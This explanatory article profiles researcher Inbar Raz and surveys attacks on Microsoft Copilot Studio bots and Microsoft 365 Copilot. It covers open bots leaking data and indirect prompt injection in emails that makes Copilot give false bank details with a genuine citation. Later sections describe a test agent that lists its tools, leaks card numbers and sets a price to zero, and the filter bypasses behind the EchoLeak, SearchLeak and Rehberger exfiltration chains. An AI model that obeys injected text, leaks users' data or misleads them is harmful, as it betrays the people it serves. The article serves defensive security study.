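# Inbar Raz on the security risks of enterprise AI copilots and agents

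## Who Inbar Raz is and which products Raz examines

Inbar Raz is an Israeli security researcher and VP of Research at Zenity, a company that sells protection for AI agents. Raz's background is in reverse engineering, or taking finished products apart to learn how they work. Since 2024, Raz has given conference talks about the AI assistants that companies connect to their email, files and business software. Their central claim is that an assistant that can read company data and act on it for an employee can do the same for an attacker. The abstract of *0click Enterprise compromise* (2025), a talk Raz gave at the Dutch hacker camp WHY2025, describes the assistants' tools as working "on behalf of users – or a malicious attacker once hijacked".

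In these talks, an attacker can often succeed by getting the right text in front of an assistant, or by finding one that its builder left open to strangers, and rarely needs to steal a password or break into a server. Raz's talk at the hack.lu conference in 2024 covered chatbots that employees build themselves. The Disobey 2025 talk covered attacks that use Microsoft's own assistant against the company that bought it, and the WHY2025 talk covered zero-click attacks, which succeed without the victim doing anything.

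### Career

Raz started programming at 9 on a Dragon 64 home computer, got a PC at 13 and took up reverse engineering at 14, according to an older speaker biography, InfoconDB's *Inbar Raz*. It also calls Raz a key figure in the Israeli scene around bulletin boards, the dial-up forums that came before the web.

The Org, a site that collects career histories, has the fullest set of dates for Raz's jobs. According to the site, Raz led a section in an elite unit of Israeli military intelligence in 2006, then moved to the security company Check Point in 2011 to build and run its malware and vulnerability research group. In 2015 Raz joined PerimeterX and worked on bots and automated attacks on websites. Raz moved to Argus Cyber Security around 2018, working first on aviation and then on cars, and became VP of Research at Hunters in 2021. Raz joined Zenity in July 2023.

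The older biographies mostly bear this out. InfoconDB's text dates from the Argus period and gives three years at Check Point and two at PerimeterX, which fits if there was some slack between jobs. Dark Reading's *Inbar Raz* has the PerimeterX post and Fundación Bankinter's *Inbar Raz* the one at Hunters. The date that does not fit is the first. On The Org the career begins in 2006, yet the Argus-era biography claims more than 25 years of experience, so that count must start in the early 1990s or before. (The counting is loose in any case: the Hunters-era biography has "more than 30 years", and the later Zenity ones have "close to 30".)

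While at PerimeterX, Raz studied bots on dating apps, beginning by building the perfect Tinder profile. Kaspersky's *Booby trapped app* (2017) led with the finding that men clicked on 70% of the links they received in messages from attractive women. Tinder delivered the messages as it should and people trusted them, so the clicks didn't depend on a flaw in the app's code. Much of Raz's later work on AI assistants similarly involves products that do roughly what their designers intended, but in a way that benefits an outsider.

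Raz has also examined more mechanical targets. Kaspersky's *Small hacks* covers a talk in which Raz explained how to hack a café chain's loyalty cards, a taxi service and an airport, and SC Media's *When Public Payphones Become Smart Phones* is a podcast episode about Raz's research on payphones. Raz has also spoken at BlueHat IL, Microsoft's security conference in Israel. The talk was probably about the country's Telecard payphones, which came into service in 1990, although the abstract doesn't name a speaker. According to the abstract, the talk goes from breaking into the chassis to running code on the phone.

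In November 2026, the *Authors* page of Zenity's research blog, Zenity Labs, still listed Raz as VP of Research, with six articles. Raz's latest post on the blog's *Security Research* page is a Spanish version of the slides from a talk at the ekoparty 2026 conference. The talk was about PleaseFix, which Zenity's *AI Agent Security Black Hat Recap* (2026) describes as a class of zero-click flaws affecting every major AI-driven web browser the team tested.

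### The products

Most of the examples in the talks come from Microsoft. The outline of Raz and Bargury's *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2024), the hack.lu talk, gives a practical reason: Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI, and its software already sits inside companies, next to their data. (Michael Bargury is Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer.)

The oldest layer is the low-code/no-code platform, a tool that lets employees build apps and automations with little or no programming. Microsoft's family of these products is the Power Platform, which connects to a company's Microsoft 365 data. For example, someone in human resources who is tired of answering questions about holiday allowance can drag a few boxes together on a screen to make an app that answers them. The employee who builds the app is called its maker. The app reaches the holiday records through a connector, a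 ready-made link that lets an app or agent read or change data in another system. Raz and Bargury put the number of data connectors at over 1,500 in their outline. A professional developer may never review the finished app, which has hardly any code.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building custom chatbots and agents, applies the same approach to AI. Our maker in human resources can now use it to build a bot that answers the holiday questions in conversation. Raz and Bargury call generative AI as a whole "a No Code movement", and the people who build with it often don't think about who else might talk to the bot.

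Microsoft 365 Copilot is a separate product from Copilot Studio, despite the similar name. It is Microsoft's ready-made assistant, and it reads a user's work email, files, chats and calendar without a maker having to choose each source. A Copilot Studio bot can reach whatever its maker connected it to, which is usually much less.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act, sometimes without a person starting or approving each action. Raz and Bargury distinguish agents from copilots by the role of the user. A copilot acts when somebody asks it to, whereas an agent might start work because an email arrived. In principle, then, there is a human intention behind everything a copilot does, and vendors offered this as the answer to worries about uncontrolled AI in companies. The distinction had weakened by the time of the WHY2025 talk. According to its abstract, "AI assistants have morphed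 into agents."

### Prompt injection

These products are all exposed to prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. This matters most for bots that outsiders can reach. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in material that someone else's assistant will read later, such as an email, a document or a web page.

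In a harmless example, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's email. The email gives new delivery dates and, near the bottom, contains an instruction to end any summary with a rhyme about penguins. A human secretary would find this odd and leave the rhyme out. The assistant, however, receives the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email as one long run of text. Labels can mark where the email begins, and developers train models not to follow instructions that come after such a label, but this training only makes the assistant less likely to follow them. It still cannot reliably tell the supplier's instruction from the employee's request, so it sometimes includes the rhyme.

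Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by passing commands and data separately. Raz and Bargury list that kind of separation among their principles for building safer copilots, but it is hard to achieve in a language model, which receives both as text.

A rhyme does no damage, but other injected instructions can, depending on what the assistant can read and which tools it has. This is why Raz focuses so much on connectors and permissions. UNU (2026), the United Nations University, described a more harmful case that the security company Varonis had reported to Microsoft. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, Copilot wrote the attacker's directions into the memory it keeps between sessions. The directions remained there even after the user changed their password. Microsoft released a patch in August 2026.

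A patch closes one route of attack, and Raz does not expect a general fix. In the WHY2025 abstract, prompt injection "is not another bug we can fix" but a security problem that organisations can manage. Zenity says the same in *Reflections from the AI Agent Security Summit*, as one would expect from a company that sells help with managing the problem, but people outside Zenity describe the situation similarly. On SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge, who breaks into AI systems for a living, recalled that everyone knew about the risk in the chatbot era, but "we didn't quite figure out how to solve that problem" before the industry gave the same systems autonomy.

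### Who did the work

It is harder to tell which of the findings are Raz's own. Two listings for the hack.lu talk have the same abstract and the same slot, 10:15 on 24 October. hack.lu's *Michael Bargury* page names both speakers, but the later archive page, hack.lu's *Inbar Raz*, names only Raz, who may simply have ended up giving the talk without Bargury. The Disobey 2025 programme lists both speakers for a talk on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Bargury had already presented on that subject in 2024 at Black Hat USA, the large Las Vegas security conference, and Zenity Labs' *Talks* page credits the materials for that presentation, "Living off Microsoft Copilot", to Bargury alone.

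WHY2025's *Inbar Raz* (2025) page lists Raz as the only speaker. Apart from a short introduction, its abstract matches almost word for word the one for Zenity's talk at Black Hat USA the same month, which is preserved in Thinkst's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025) entry. Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* (2025) described Bargury as presenting the Black Hat demonstration. So "we" is best read as Zenity where the WHY2025 abstract mentions an attack that "we demonstrated" the year before.

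That "we" includes many people. Zenity Labs has 22 named authors on its blog, and several have written far more there than Raz. Avishai Efrat and Tamir Ishay Sharbat have 18 articles each, and Bargury has 16. These counts are a reason to treat Raz as the presenter of a finding and the team as its source, unless a post or paper credits someone in particular. They are a poor measure of what a head of research contributes, though, because much of that job is directing other people's work.

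### Zenity's commercial interest

Zenity sells protection against the attacks its researchers demonstrate. In *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, Deutscher (2026) describes software that maps the AI agents on a company's network, records which tools and data each can reach, and flags overly broad permissions, such as permission to change a database the agent only needs to read. The software checks each action against the customer's rules and can block the action or shut the agent down.

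Ben Kliger and Bargury, both formerly of Microsoft, founded Zenity about five years ago, before the generative AI boom. The company has since shifted its focus toward AI agents, as Raz's speaker biographies show. BSidesTLV's *Inbar Raz* page describes Zenity as a platform for "securing and monitoring Low-Code/No-Code development", while the later WHY2025 biography lists generative AI and agents first. The shift suited the team's research because many of the new AI tools ran on low-code platforms the team already knew.

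In August 2026 Zenity raised $125 million in a round led by the investment firm Norwest, with SoftBank, Hitachi and LG funds joining (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*). Kliger's pitch was that other security products screen what people type into a model, while Zenity watches what the agent then does.

This commercial interest doesn't make a demonstration false, and the vendor can check whether an attack on its product works. The interest matters more for claims about how common or likely the problems are, because frightened customers are more likely to buy. For instance, the hack.lu abstract describes data leakage from Copilot Studio bots as "probable, not just possible", which is a judgement about how a large number of companies have set up their bots.

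On 3 December 2026, F5, an American maker of networking and security software, announced that it would buy Zenity. Reports of the price differ. F5's figure is about $700 million, according to Otto (2026) in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. Part of the gap may be shares meant to keep employees from leaving, which EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) describes as additional to the $700 million. EconoTimes also reports that the price is on a "cash-free, debt-free basis". Such a price normally excludes the acquired company's cash, which the buyer pays for separately, and Zenity had raised $125 million only four months earlier. The shares and the cash together could explain most of the difference,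 though none of these reports includes that calculation.

Globes puts Bargury's share of the company at 10%, worth about $100 million in cash plus some stock, and expects employees to receive F5 shares as well. The deal still needs regulatory approval, and F5 plans to complete it by April 2027.

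## Low-code apps and Copilot Studio bots open to outsiders

Before Zenity's researchers turned to chatbots, they studied the apps that employees build on the Power Platform, and one of their findings concerned guest accounts. A company that works with a supplier can invite the supplier's staff into its Microsoft 365 environment as guests, which is safer than emailing files. Guests log in through EntraID, Microsoft's identity system, and the company can apply the same login checks to them as to its own employees. Guests should see only what somebody has shared with them. But at Black Hat USA in August 2023, Bargury showed in *All You Need Is Guest* that they could reach company databases through Power Apps, the part of the Power Platform for building apps.

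### Guest accounts and shared connections

An app needs access to the data it displays. A professional developer would usually get a separate account for the app, with only the permissions it needs. Makers can't normally create such accounts, so they log in to the database as themselves, and the Power Platform stores that login as a "connection". Zenity Labs' *The Long and Winding Road of DLP Patches in Power Platform* (2024) calls connections "effectively credentials". The maker can share a connection with colleagues, who can then use the maker's access without seeing the password.

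Makers could also share a connection with "everyone," which included guests. For example, an accountant who chose that option to avoid entering forty names would also have given a supplier with a guest account access to the customer database. Bargury said Power Platform had about 8 million active developers, so even a rare mistake would occur at many companies.

A guest could get around the two remaining obstacles. Guests have no Power Apps licence by default, but according to The Register's *Microsoft 365 guests + Power Apps = security nightmare* (2023), a trial licence solved this. The company might also have blocked the connector with Power Platform's data loss prevention (DLP) policies. These mostly listed which connectors makers could use and did not inspect the data itself. They also applied to apps and not to the connections behind them, so a guest could avoid the block by using a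 connection directly.

Microsoft closed this gap in stages. Its first fix, in November 2023, stopped makers from creating connections that a policy blocked, but existing connections kept working. A company that banned database connectors could still have thousands of old connections to find and check. When Zenity Labs tested again in 2024, blocking a connector disabled the existing connections too. The team found no clear timeline from Microsoft and used edits to the product's documentation to date the change to around May 2024. Microsoft also added a setting that leaves guests out of "everyone".

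Makers can still share their logins with colleagues, which Zenity considers the real problem. Zenity Labs concedes that this sharing also makes the platform valuable, because an app is of little use if only its maker can open it.

Credit for this research belongs mainly to Bargury, who reported the DLP gap to Microsoft in June 2023, a month before Raz joined Zenity. Raz did present it later. Class Central's *Exploiting EntraID Guest Access* lists a recording from x33fcon, a Polish security conference, under both their names, and ITSEC Newsletter's *x33fcon 2024* (2024) dates the event to 13–14 June. Raz may well have also given the talk at BSidesTLV, a conference in Tel Aviv, but the conference pages don't confirm it. BSidesTLV's abstract doesn't name a speaker, and the same text appears in the programme of t2 (2024), a Finnish conference, under Bargury's name alone. BSidesTLV's *Inbar Raz*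 page shows that Raz spoke at the event but doesn't name a talk.

### From shared apps to shared bots

Raz spoke about Copilot Studio at hack.lu on 24 October 2024. The outline of *The good, the bad, and the ugly* describes generative AI as "a No Code movement", which connects the subject to the earlier work. A Copilot Studio bot reaches company data through the same connectors and stored logins as a low-code app, so makers can overshare a bot much as they overshared connections. The bot is easier to misuse, though, because anyone who finds an open one can ask it questions in plain English, while a guest with a shared database connection had to know how to query a database.

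Bargury also presented much of this material before Raz did. According to Silberman's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities*, Bargury and the Zenity team published a video on six weaknesses in the product when it was only weeks old. Bargury expanded the list to fifteen for a Black Hat talk in August 2024. The abstract for a later version of that talk, in DeveloperWeek's *15 Ways to Break Microsoft Copilot* (2025), shares whole paragraphs with the hack.lu abstract.

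According to Raz and Bargury, Microsoft defends its copilots by saying that a copilot inherits its user's permissions and so can't show people anything they couldn't already open. In their outline, they counter this with four default settings in Copilot Studio.

The most serious default made new bots accessible from the internet without a login, so makers who never thought about outsiders gave them access. Another default shared the bot with the whole organisation, which is a smaller audience but still a problem if the bot can retrieve information meant only for the finance department.

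A bot could also offer authentication without enforcing it, so visitors who skipped the login could still talk to it. A maker who had set up a login without requiring it could easily believe that the bot was private.

The last of the four let every user act with the maker's identity. If the bot looks up records with its maker's stored login, it inherits the maker's permissions, whoever is typing. Microsoft's argument fails here because the person asking is not the person whose permissions apply. Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024) reports Bargury's account that, when the bot also doesn't require users to log in, a stranger on the internet can question it and act under its maker's name.

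The borrowed identity also makes misuse hard to notice. According to the outline, a company cannot tell the copilot's activity from the user's, so a stranger's lookup can appear in the records as the maker's own activity. The outline also lists cases where one user gets a copilot to act on behalf of another, which Raz and Bargury call a breakdown of user isolation.

Many companies tag documents with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential", and their DLP software checks for the label when somebody tries to send a file outside the company. A bot that answers a question from a confidential document writes new text, which Raz and Bargury say doesn't carry the label. DLP software that relies on labels therefore can't detect that the text is confidential. Software that searches the text itself, such as by looking for card numbers, might still catch some of it.

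### One bot, from its maker's choices to a leak

These weaknesses do the most damage when combined. Bargury's Black Hat slides illustrate this with a story about Jill, who works in finance and builds a bot to stop colleagues asking the same questions, and Jack, the new head of security, who ends up in hospital with a heart attack. The holiday bot from our human resources example could go wrong in a similar way.

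The holiday policy is on an internal SharePoint site (where Microsoft 365 customers keep shared documents), so the maker starts by giving the bot a link to the department's section. According to the slides, the bot then gets access to every page beneath that link, including pages added later. In March a colleague who has never heard of the bot puts a spreadsheet of proposed pay rises there, labelled "Confidential".

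Next, the maker chooses whose login the bot will use. If it uses each employee's own login, some employees get error messages because they don't have access to the department's site. The maker picks their own login instead, since the bot then works for everybody. Warehouse staff don't have company laptops and want to check their holidays by phone, so the maker also publishes the bot on a web page and lets people use it without signing in.

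A stranger finds the page in June. They ask how many days of holiday new employees get, and the bot answers correctly. They then ask about the company's salary plans for next year. The bot searches the pages it can reach, finds the spreadsheet and summarises it, leaving out its label. The company's records show the maker's account opening a file that the maker is allowed to open.

The stranger didn't need prompt injection or a flaw in Microsoft's code. The maker had a sensible reason for each choice. Requiring a login would have kept the stranger out, but the warehouse staff could still have read about the pay rises. If the bot had used each visitor's own login, neither the stranger nor most employees would have had access to the spreadsheet.

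The slides list other ways such a bot can go wrong, some of which need no attacker. A maker can upload a file without noticing its hidden metadata, or write a login directly into an automation, where the language model may read it and repeat it in an answer. Copilot Studio had an option to ask for confirmation before a bot did something destructive, but it was off by default in August 2024.

### The scan for public bots

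To find out how many bots were open, Zenity built CopilotHunter, a tool that searches the internet for public Copilot Studio bots. According to Zenity's *Assess your risk from AI apps, copilots, agents, and bots*, the tool needs no credentials. The bots' web addresses follow a pattern, so the tool can try likely addresses and note which ones belong to real bots. It then checks which bots an outsider can chat with.

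The next step is fuzzing, which means sending a system many varied inputs to see how it reacts. Raz and Bargury's outline proposes using generative AI to write the inputs, so that one AI system questions another until the second reveals something. The tool may not have done this at first, since the Black Hat slides list only "basic bot interaction" among its functions in August 2024, with advanced interaction still to come.

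Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024) credits Avishai Efrat with demonstrating the scan. In the same post, Zenity Labs released CopilotHunter to the public and encouraged companies to try it on their own bots, though attackers can download it too.

The abstract of the hack.lu talk mentions "thousands of accessible bots", while Bargury told Dark Reading in August that "we found tens of thousands of them". Zenity's published material doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the abstract is older than the talk. It promises to release CopilotHunter, which had been public for more than two months by the time of the talk, and the 2025 DeveloperWeek abstract still has "thousands". The two figures may also count different things. Bargury described finding the bots first and then testing which would respond, so his team could have found tens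 of thousands, of which thousands responded.

The Daily Telegraph (2024) reported Zenity's findings that a typical Fortune 500 company ran around 3,000 Copilot bots and that the public could operate 63% of private business chatbots. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* makes the weaker claim that 63% of the bots are discoverable online, and multiplies the two figures to get about 2,000 exposed bots per company.

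That result is hard to reconcile with the scan. If each Fortune 500 company had 1,890 open bots (63% of 3,000), those companies alone would have 945,000, many times the number Bargury reported finding. Either the scan missed most of the open bots or, more likely, the 63% comes from a different group of bots than the 3,000.

Companies put some bots on the internet on purpose, to answer customers' questions about opening hours or deliveries, so an open bot doesn't necessarily leak sensitive data. According to the hack.lu abstract, the scan found sensitive data and corporate credentials, which is good evidence that bots leak outside the laboratory. The abstract doesn't give the share of bots that leaked, so it is difficult to judge how likely a leak is at any one company.

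### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had already changed the worst default by the time Raz spoke. According to the Black Hat slides from August 2024, new bots default to "Teams", which restricts them to Microsoft's workplace chat program, where users have already logged in. The slides add that this "wasn't always the default" and that the screen practically encourages makers to change it. The hack.lu outline nevertheless lists public bots without login among the defaults, which was true only of older bots.

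PC Gamer reports that Microsoft made the change after Zenity raised the problem, and that it didn't help bots built earlier. A default applies only when a maker creates a bot, so existing bots keep their old setting until someone changes it. Microsoft could have closed all the old bots at once, but that would have cut off customers who wanted theirs to be public. The first fix for shared connections had the same limitation.

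The maker's login was also the default "for many months", according to Zenity Labs, and it remained popular after Microsoft changed the default. It saves makers from the error messages that our maker in human resources ran into, so the new default is less convenient for them.

Administrators can now also block bots across the whole company if they don't require a login, which Zenity Labs recommends. They can turn off channels such as Facebook that take a bot outside the company, too. But these switches are part of the Power Platform's DLP policies, which the same post describes as "not a security mechanism" and very easy to bypass. The advice still makes sense if the main danger is careless makers, who aren't trying to bypass the policies.

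Microsoft said publicly that the methods in Bargury's Black Hat work "require prior compromise of a system or social engineering", as quoted by PC Gamer. That does not fit a bot that answers anyone who opens its web page. The reply makes more sense as an answer to the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Bargury showed at the same conference.

Under the defaults of August 2024, our holiday bot would have leaked data only if its maker had moved it out of Teams and chosen to let it use their own login. This improvement weakens the part of Raz and Bargury's case that rests on insecure defaults, but it does little for bots that have to deal with strangers. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) covers one such case, in which a replica of a customer-service agent emailed customer records to Zenity's researchers.

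### The remedies and Tenable's travel agent

In their outline, Raz and Bargury advise builders of bots like these to separate instructions from data, avoid giving the AI too much power, and isolate each user's context from everyone else's. The separation is hard to achieve with language models, but the other two principles don't depend on how the model processes text. For example, a bot that can't open the pay spreadsheet won't reveal its contents, whatever a user asks.

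An experiment by Tenable, another security company, gives some idea of how much these principles matter. For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), Tenable's researchers built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio that could create, look up and change bookings without a human. The bookings were in a SharePoint file with invented customers and card numbers. The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions and then tried to get around them.

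The agent at first refused to reveal what tools it had, but it listed them all after the researchers used direct prompt injection, rewording the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions.

Getting the card numbers was simpler. Tenable had given the agent a tool that fetches one booking at a time, expecting this to limit customers to their own bookings. When the researchers asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent used the tool three times and returned the card details from all three. Tenable describes this as "just a straightforward prompt". Nothing in the set-up checked whether a booking belonged to the person asking, a mistake programmers have made on ordinary websites for decades. A customer who guessed one valid number could therefore have read a stranger's booking even if the agent had fetched only one per request.

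With just a prompt injection, the researchers also made the agent lower the price of their holiday from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates, but that permission covered every field in the record, including the price.

Isolating users would have prevented the leak if the software around the model did the checking. Limiting the agent's powers would have prevented the free holiday, since an agent that can't write to the price field can't make a trip free. Tenable similarly recommends splitting up data stores so that an agent reaches only what it needs, and limiting which fields it can change. Separating instructions from data might have stopped the agent from listing its tools, but it wouldn't have protected the card numbers, because customers are supposed to ask for bookings.

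Tenable's result therefore gives Raz and Bargury's case support from outside Zenity, although Tenable also sells protection for AI systems. It can't show how common such agents are, because the researchers designed this one themselves, and a careful travel company wouldn't keep card numbers in a shared file next to the bookings. Better login defaults would have made little difference here, since an agent that sells holidays has to talk to the public.

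## Microsoft 365 Copilot used against its own company

A company's Microsoft 365 Copilot answers only logged-in employees, so a stranger can't open it as they could our holiday bot. It looks things up with the access rights of whoever is asking. In "Living off Microsoft Copilot", Zenity's researchers showed that attackers could still use it, either from inside an employee's account or by sending the employee something that Copilot would read later.

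Raz and Bargury's abstract for Disobey, a hacker conference held in Helsinki on 14 and 15 February 2025, is almost identical to the abstract for the original Black Hat talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), by Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues. Zenity's page for the Black Hat talk lists Gal Malka and Lana Salameh as the other two speakers. Raz appears only in the team credits on that talk's slides.

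Class Central's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a 42-minute recording of the Black Hat talk. The Disobey talk doesn't seem to have a public recording, so it isn't clear what Raz said there beyond the abstract the two talks share. The details of the argument come from the Black Hat talk.

### An attacker with an employee's account

Security researchers say attackers "live off the land" when they use tools already on the victim's systems, which attracts less attention than bringing their own. The talk applies this idea to Copilot. In its first scenario, the attacker already controls an employee's account, perhaps through a stolen password, and wants to know what the account contains and whom to trick next.

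Bargury released a tool called LOLCopilot to automate this for companies testing their own defences. According to Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), it has Copilot find the employee's closest collaborators, their important documents and any emails about password resets. It then looks up the employee's latest exchange with each collaborator and has Copilot draft a convincing reply in the employee's style. "I can send hundreds of emails on your behalf," Bargury said in an interview that Futurism quoted. In their abstract, Raz and Bargury say the tool works with the default settings of any company that has Microsoft 365 Copilot.

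An attacker with access to the account could do all this by hand, so Copilot mostly makes an existing break-in faster and more productive. In *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, Lazzaro (2024) also distinguishes these demonstrations from the ones that needed no account.

The slides state this limit openly at "halftime", where they list two failures, getting in from outside and getting data out, and say that "the outside door is closed". The second half of the talk covers how to open it.

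### An attacker who only sends a message

The second attacker has no account and, according to the slides, needs a way in, control of the assistant's instructions, and a way to take data out or cause harm.

The simplest way for an attacker to reach Copilot is by email. Microsoft Teams also works, because it lets people message employees of other companies. Copilot reads both, and according to the slides, it did not distinguish external senders from internal ones.

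Attackers can take control of Copilot through the way it answers questions. Copilot searches the employee's messages and files, then gives the results to the language model together with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The results are "just another part of the prompt", so a message among them can carry an indirect prompt injection. The attacker has to guess roughly what the employee will ask, or the search won't find the message. That isn't very hard when many people ask for a summary of their email.

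One of Sharbat's demonstrations has all three parts. In the scenario, an employee who is about to pay a supplier asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details. The attacker has already sent an email with a false account number, worded so that Copilot's search will find it. The email also contains instructions to ignore the other search results and to cite a genuine company file as the source. Copilot follows them, and the employee pays the attacker, even though no data has left the company.

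Ordinary invoice fraud also starts with an email containing a false account number, but the employee can see who sent it. In this attack, the company's own assistant gives the employee the number with a link to a real document. The link is misleading because the language model never sees the reference details that Copilot displays. It only writes a marker for the source to show, and the injected text can change that marker. An employee who opened the file and looked for the account number would discover the fraud, but the slides sarcastically suggest that people don't always check references.

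Stealing data was harder, because Copilot could reach the web only through Bing, and Microsoft had restricted links and images in Copilot's answers. Sharbat found a way around these limits, but Willison points out in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that the user still had to click a link. In the version Willison describes, Copilot looked up the answer to a yes-or-no question about a company's earnings and chose one of two links based on that answer. The attacker learned only that one answer from the click.

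### How far the comparison with remote code execution goes

Remote code execution, among the most serious kinds of security flaw, lets an outsider run their own program on somebody else's computer. Bargury told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that hijacking Copilot is "the equivalent of remote code execution in the world of LLM apps". In both cases, a computer carries out what should be data as instructions, and the attacker can then use whatever abilities the system has. The slides call the attack "remote Copilot execution" and shorten it to "~RCE", with the tilde marking the likeness as approximate.

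A hijacked Copilot can use only the tools Microsoft gave it, whereas someone who can run code on a computer can often install new programs. Copilot's standing instructions, which Zenity extracted in 2024, limited its actions to the chat. Plugins let Copilot act in other systems, so they would let an attacker do more. Raz and Bargury's abstract mentions using plugins to install a backdoor in other people's conversations, but according to the slides, the user had to have chosen the plugin.

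A language model is also less predictable than a program, because it may ignore the injected text or follow only part of it. The attacker also has to wait for an employee to ask a suitable question. The comparison is therefore more useful for explaining why prompt injection is serious than for predicting how much damage a particular attack will do.

### Why file and permission controls can miss it

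Microsoft's defence that Copilot inherits its user's permissions failed for bots that used their maker's login. It is mostly true for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it doesn't help much. The permission check only tests whether the employee may open a file, so Copilot can open any file the employee can, even if an outsider wrote the instruction to open it. In the bank details case, the only document the attacker needed was an email the attacker had sent.

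Microsoft designed Copilot to pass a document's sensitivity label on to its answer, but according to the slides, companies don't label everything and Teams messages never have labels. Sharbat also demonstrated how to use a compromised account to get sensitive content past DLP controls and Microsoft's labelling system. Zenity says this leaves no trace.

Lazzaro reports that Bargury got Copilot to reveal information its user had no permission to view, which would mean the permission check failed. Zenity's description of the demonstration mentions only DLP and labels, so Lazzaro's claim may be a misunderstanding.

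Monitoring works better against the first attacker than the second. Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's security products could detect an account suddenly holding many conversations with Copilot but would probably miss a single well-prepared message.

### The speakers' advice and Microsoft's response

In their abstract, Raz and Bargury offer recommendations on detection and hardening. On the slides, they give broad advice that companies should treat AI apps "like experimental drugs", accept responsibility for using them and concentrate on attacks that give an outsider control. They also warn that "least privilege won't save us", meaning that giving a system only the access it needs isn't enough.

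That is in some tension with the advice in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* not to give AI too much power, though the two are compatible if restricting access limits the damage without preventing the attack. A Copilot that could read only one mailbox would have fewer secrets to leak, but it could still repeat a false account number from that mailbox.

Bargury wanted tools that scan incoming material for hidden instructions, but in August 2024 he knew of none that a company could use out of the box. On its page of materials for the talk, Zenity also advertises its own product for adopting Copilot securely.

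In May 2024, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, had already presented Prompt Shields, a service that looks for both direct and indirect prompt injection. Bargury counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot and said of Microsoft's staff, "They are working really hard." But Bargury doubted that such filters could be enough, and the slides quote the programmer Simon Willison: "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI".

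After the talk, Phillip Misner, who leads Microsoft's response to AI incidents, said the company appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on fixes. Microsoft's other public reply was that the methods require an earlier break-in or social engineering. That is true of LOLCopilot and of the attack in which a user had to click a link. It is less convincing for the bank details, where the attacker manipulated Copilot and its answer then misled the employee.

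### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24299

Getting data out was the weakest part of the 2024 demonstrations. Other researchers have since found three better ways to do it, and Microsoft has fixed all three.

In January 2025, Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot later put private information into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's screen loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack bypassed four defences. The email's wording got past Microsoft's injection filter, an unusual link format got past the link filter, the image removed the need for a click, and a Teams service that Copilot's screen was allowed to contact passed the request on.

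Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack. The employee did not have to open the email, but did have to use Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the instructions took effect when the employee asked about something the email mentioned, such as leave of absence. The data at risk included earlier chats with Copilot and, in Reddy and Gujral's account, internal files.

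Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025, found further problems and completed the fix in May, before Aim published its findings in June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw (*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025). Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no real attack. The flaw's severity was 9.3 out of 10 in Microsoft's rating and 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

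SearchLeak, an attack that Varonis published in June 2026, required one click from the victim. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so The Next Web judged that ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag it. The link opened Copilot's search, and text in the address became Copilot's instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard to make such images harmless, but it ran only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image.

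Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists the data at risk as emails, login codes, meeting details and files. The published example took only an email's title, but a title can contain a login code. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which is tracked as CVE-2026-42824. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports that there was no evidence of real attacks when Varonis disclosed the flaw.

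SearchLeak got past the restriction on outside addresses much as EchoLeak had. Both sent the stolen data through a Microsoft service that Copilot's screen trusted. EchoLeak used Teams, and SearchLeak used Bing. The first route had been closed, but a similar one was still open a year later.

The independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported the Copilot vulnerability CVE-2026-24299 to Microsoft in October 2025 and described it in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. In his attack, the victim opened a shared Word document with hidden instructions and typed anything to Copilot, even "hi there". Copilot then found an email, put its contents in a web address and displayed a small web page that contacted that address. Any email, Teams message or file the user could read was at risk. Microsoft finished the fix on 5 March 2026, and Rehberger mentions no real attack.

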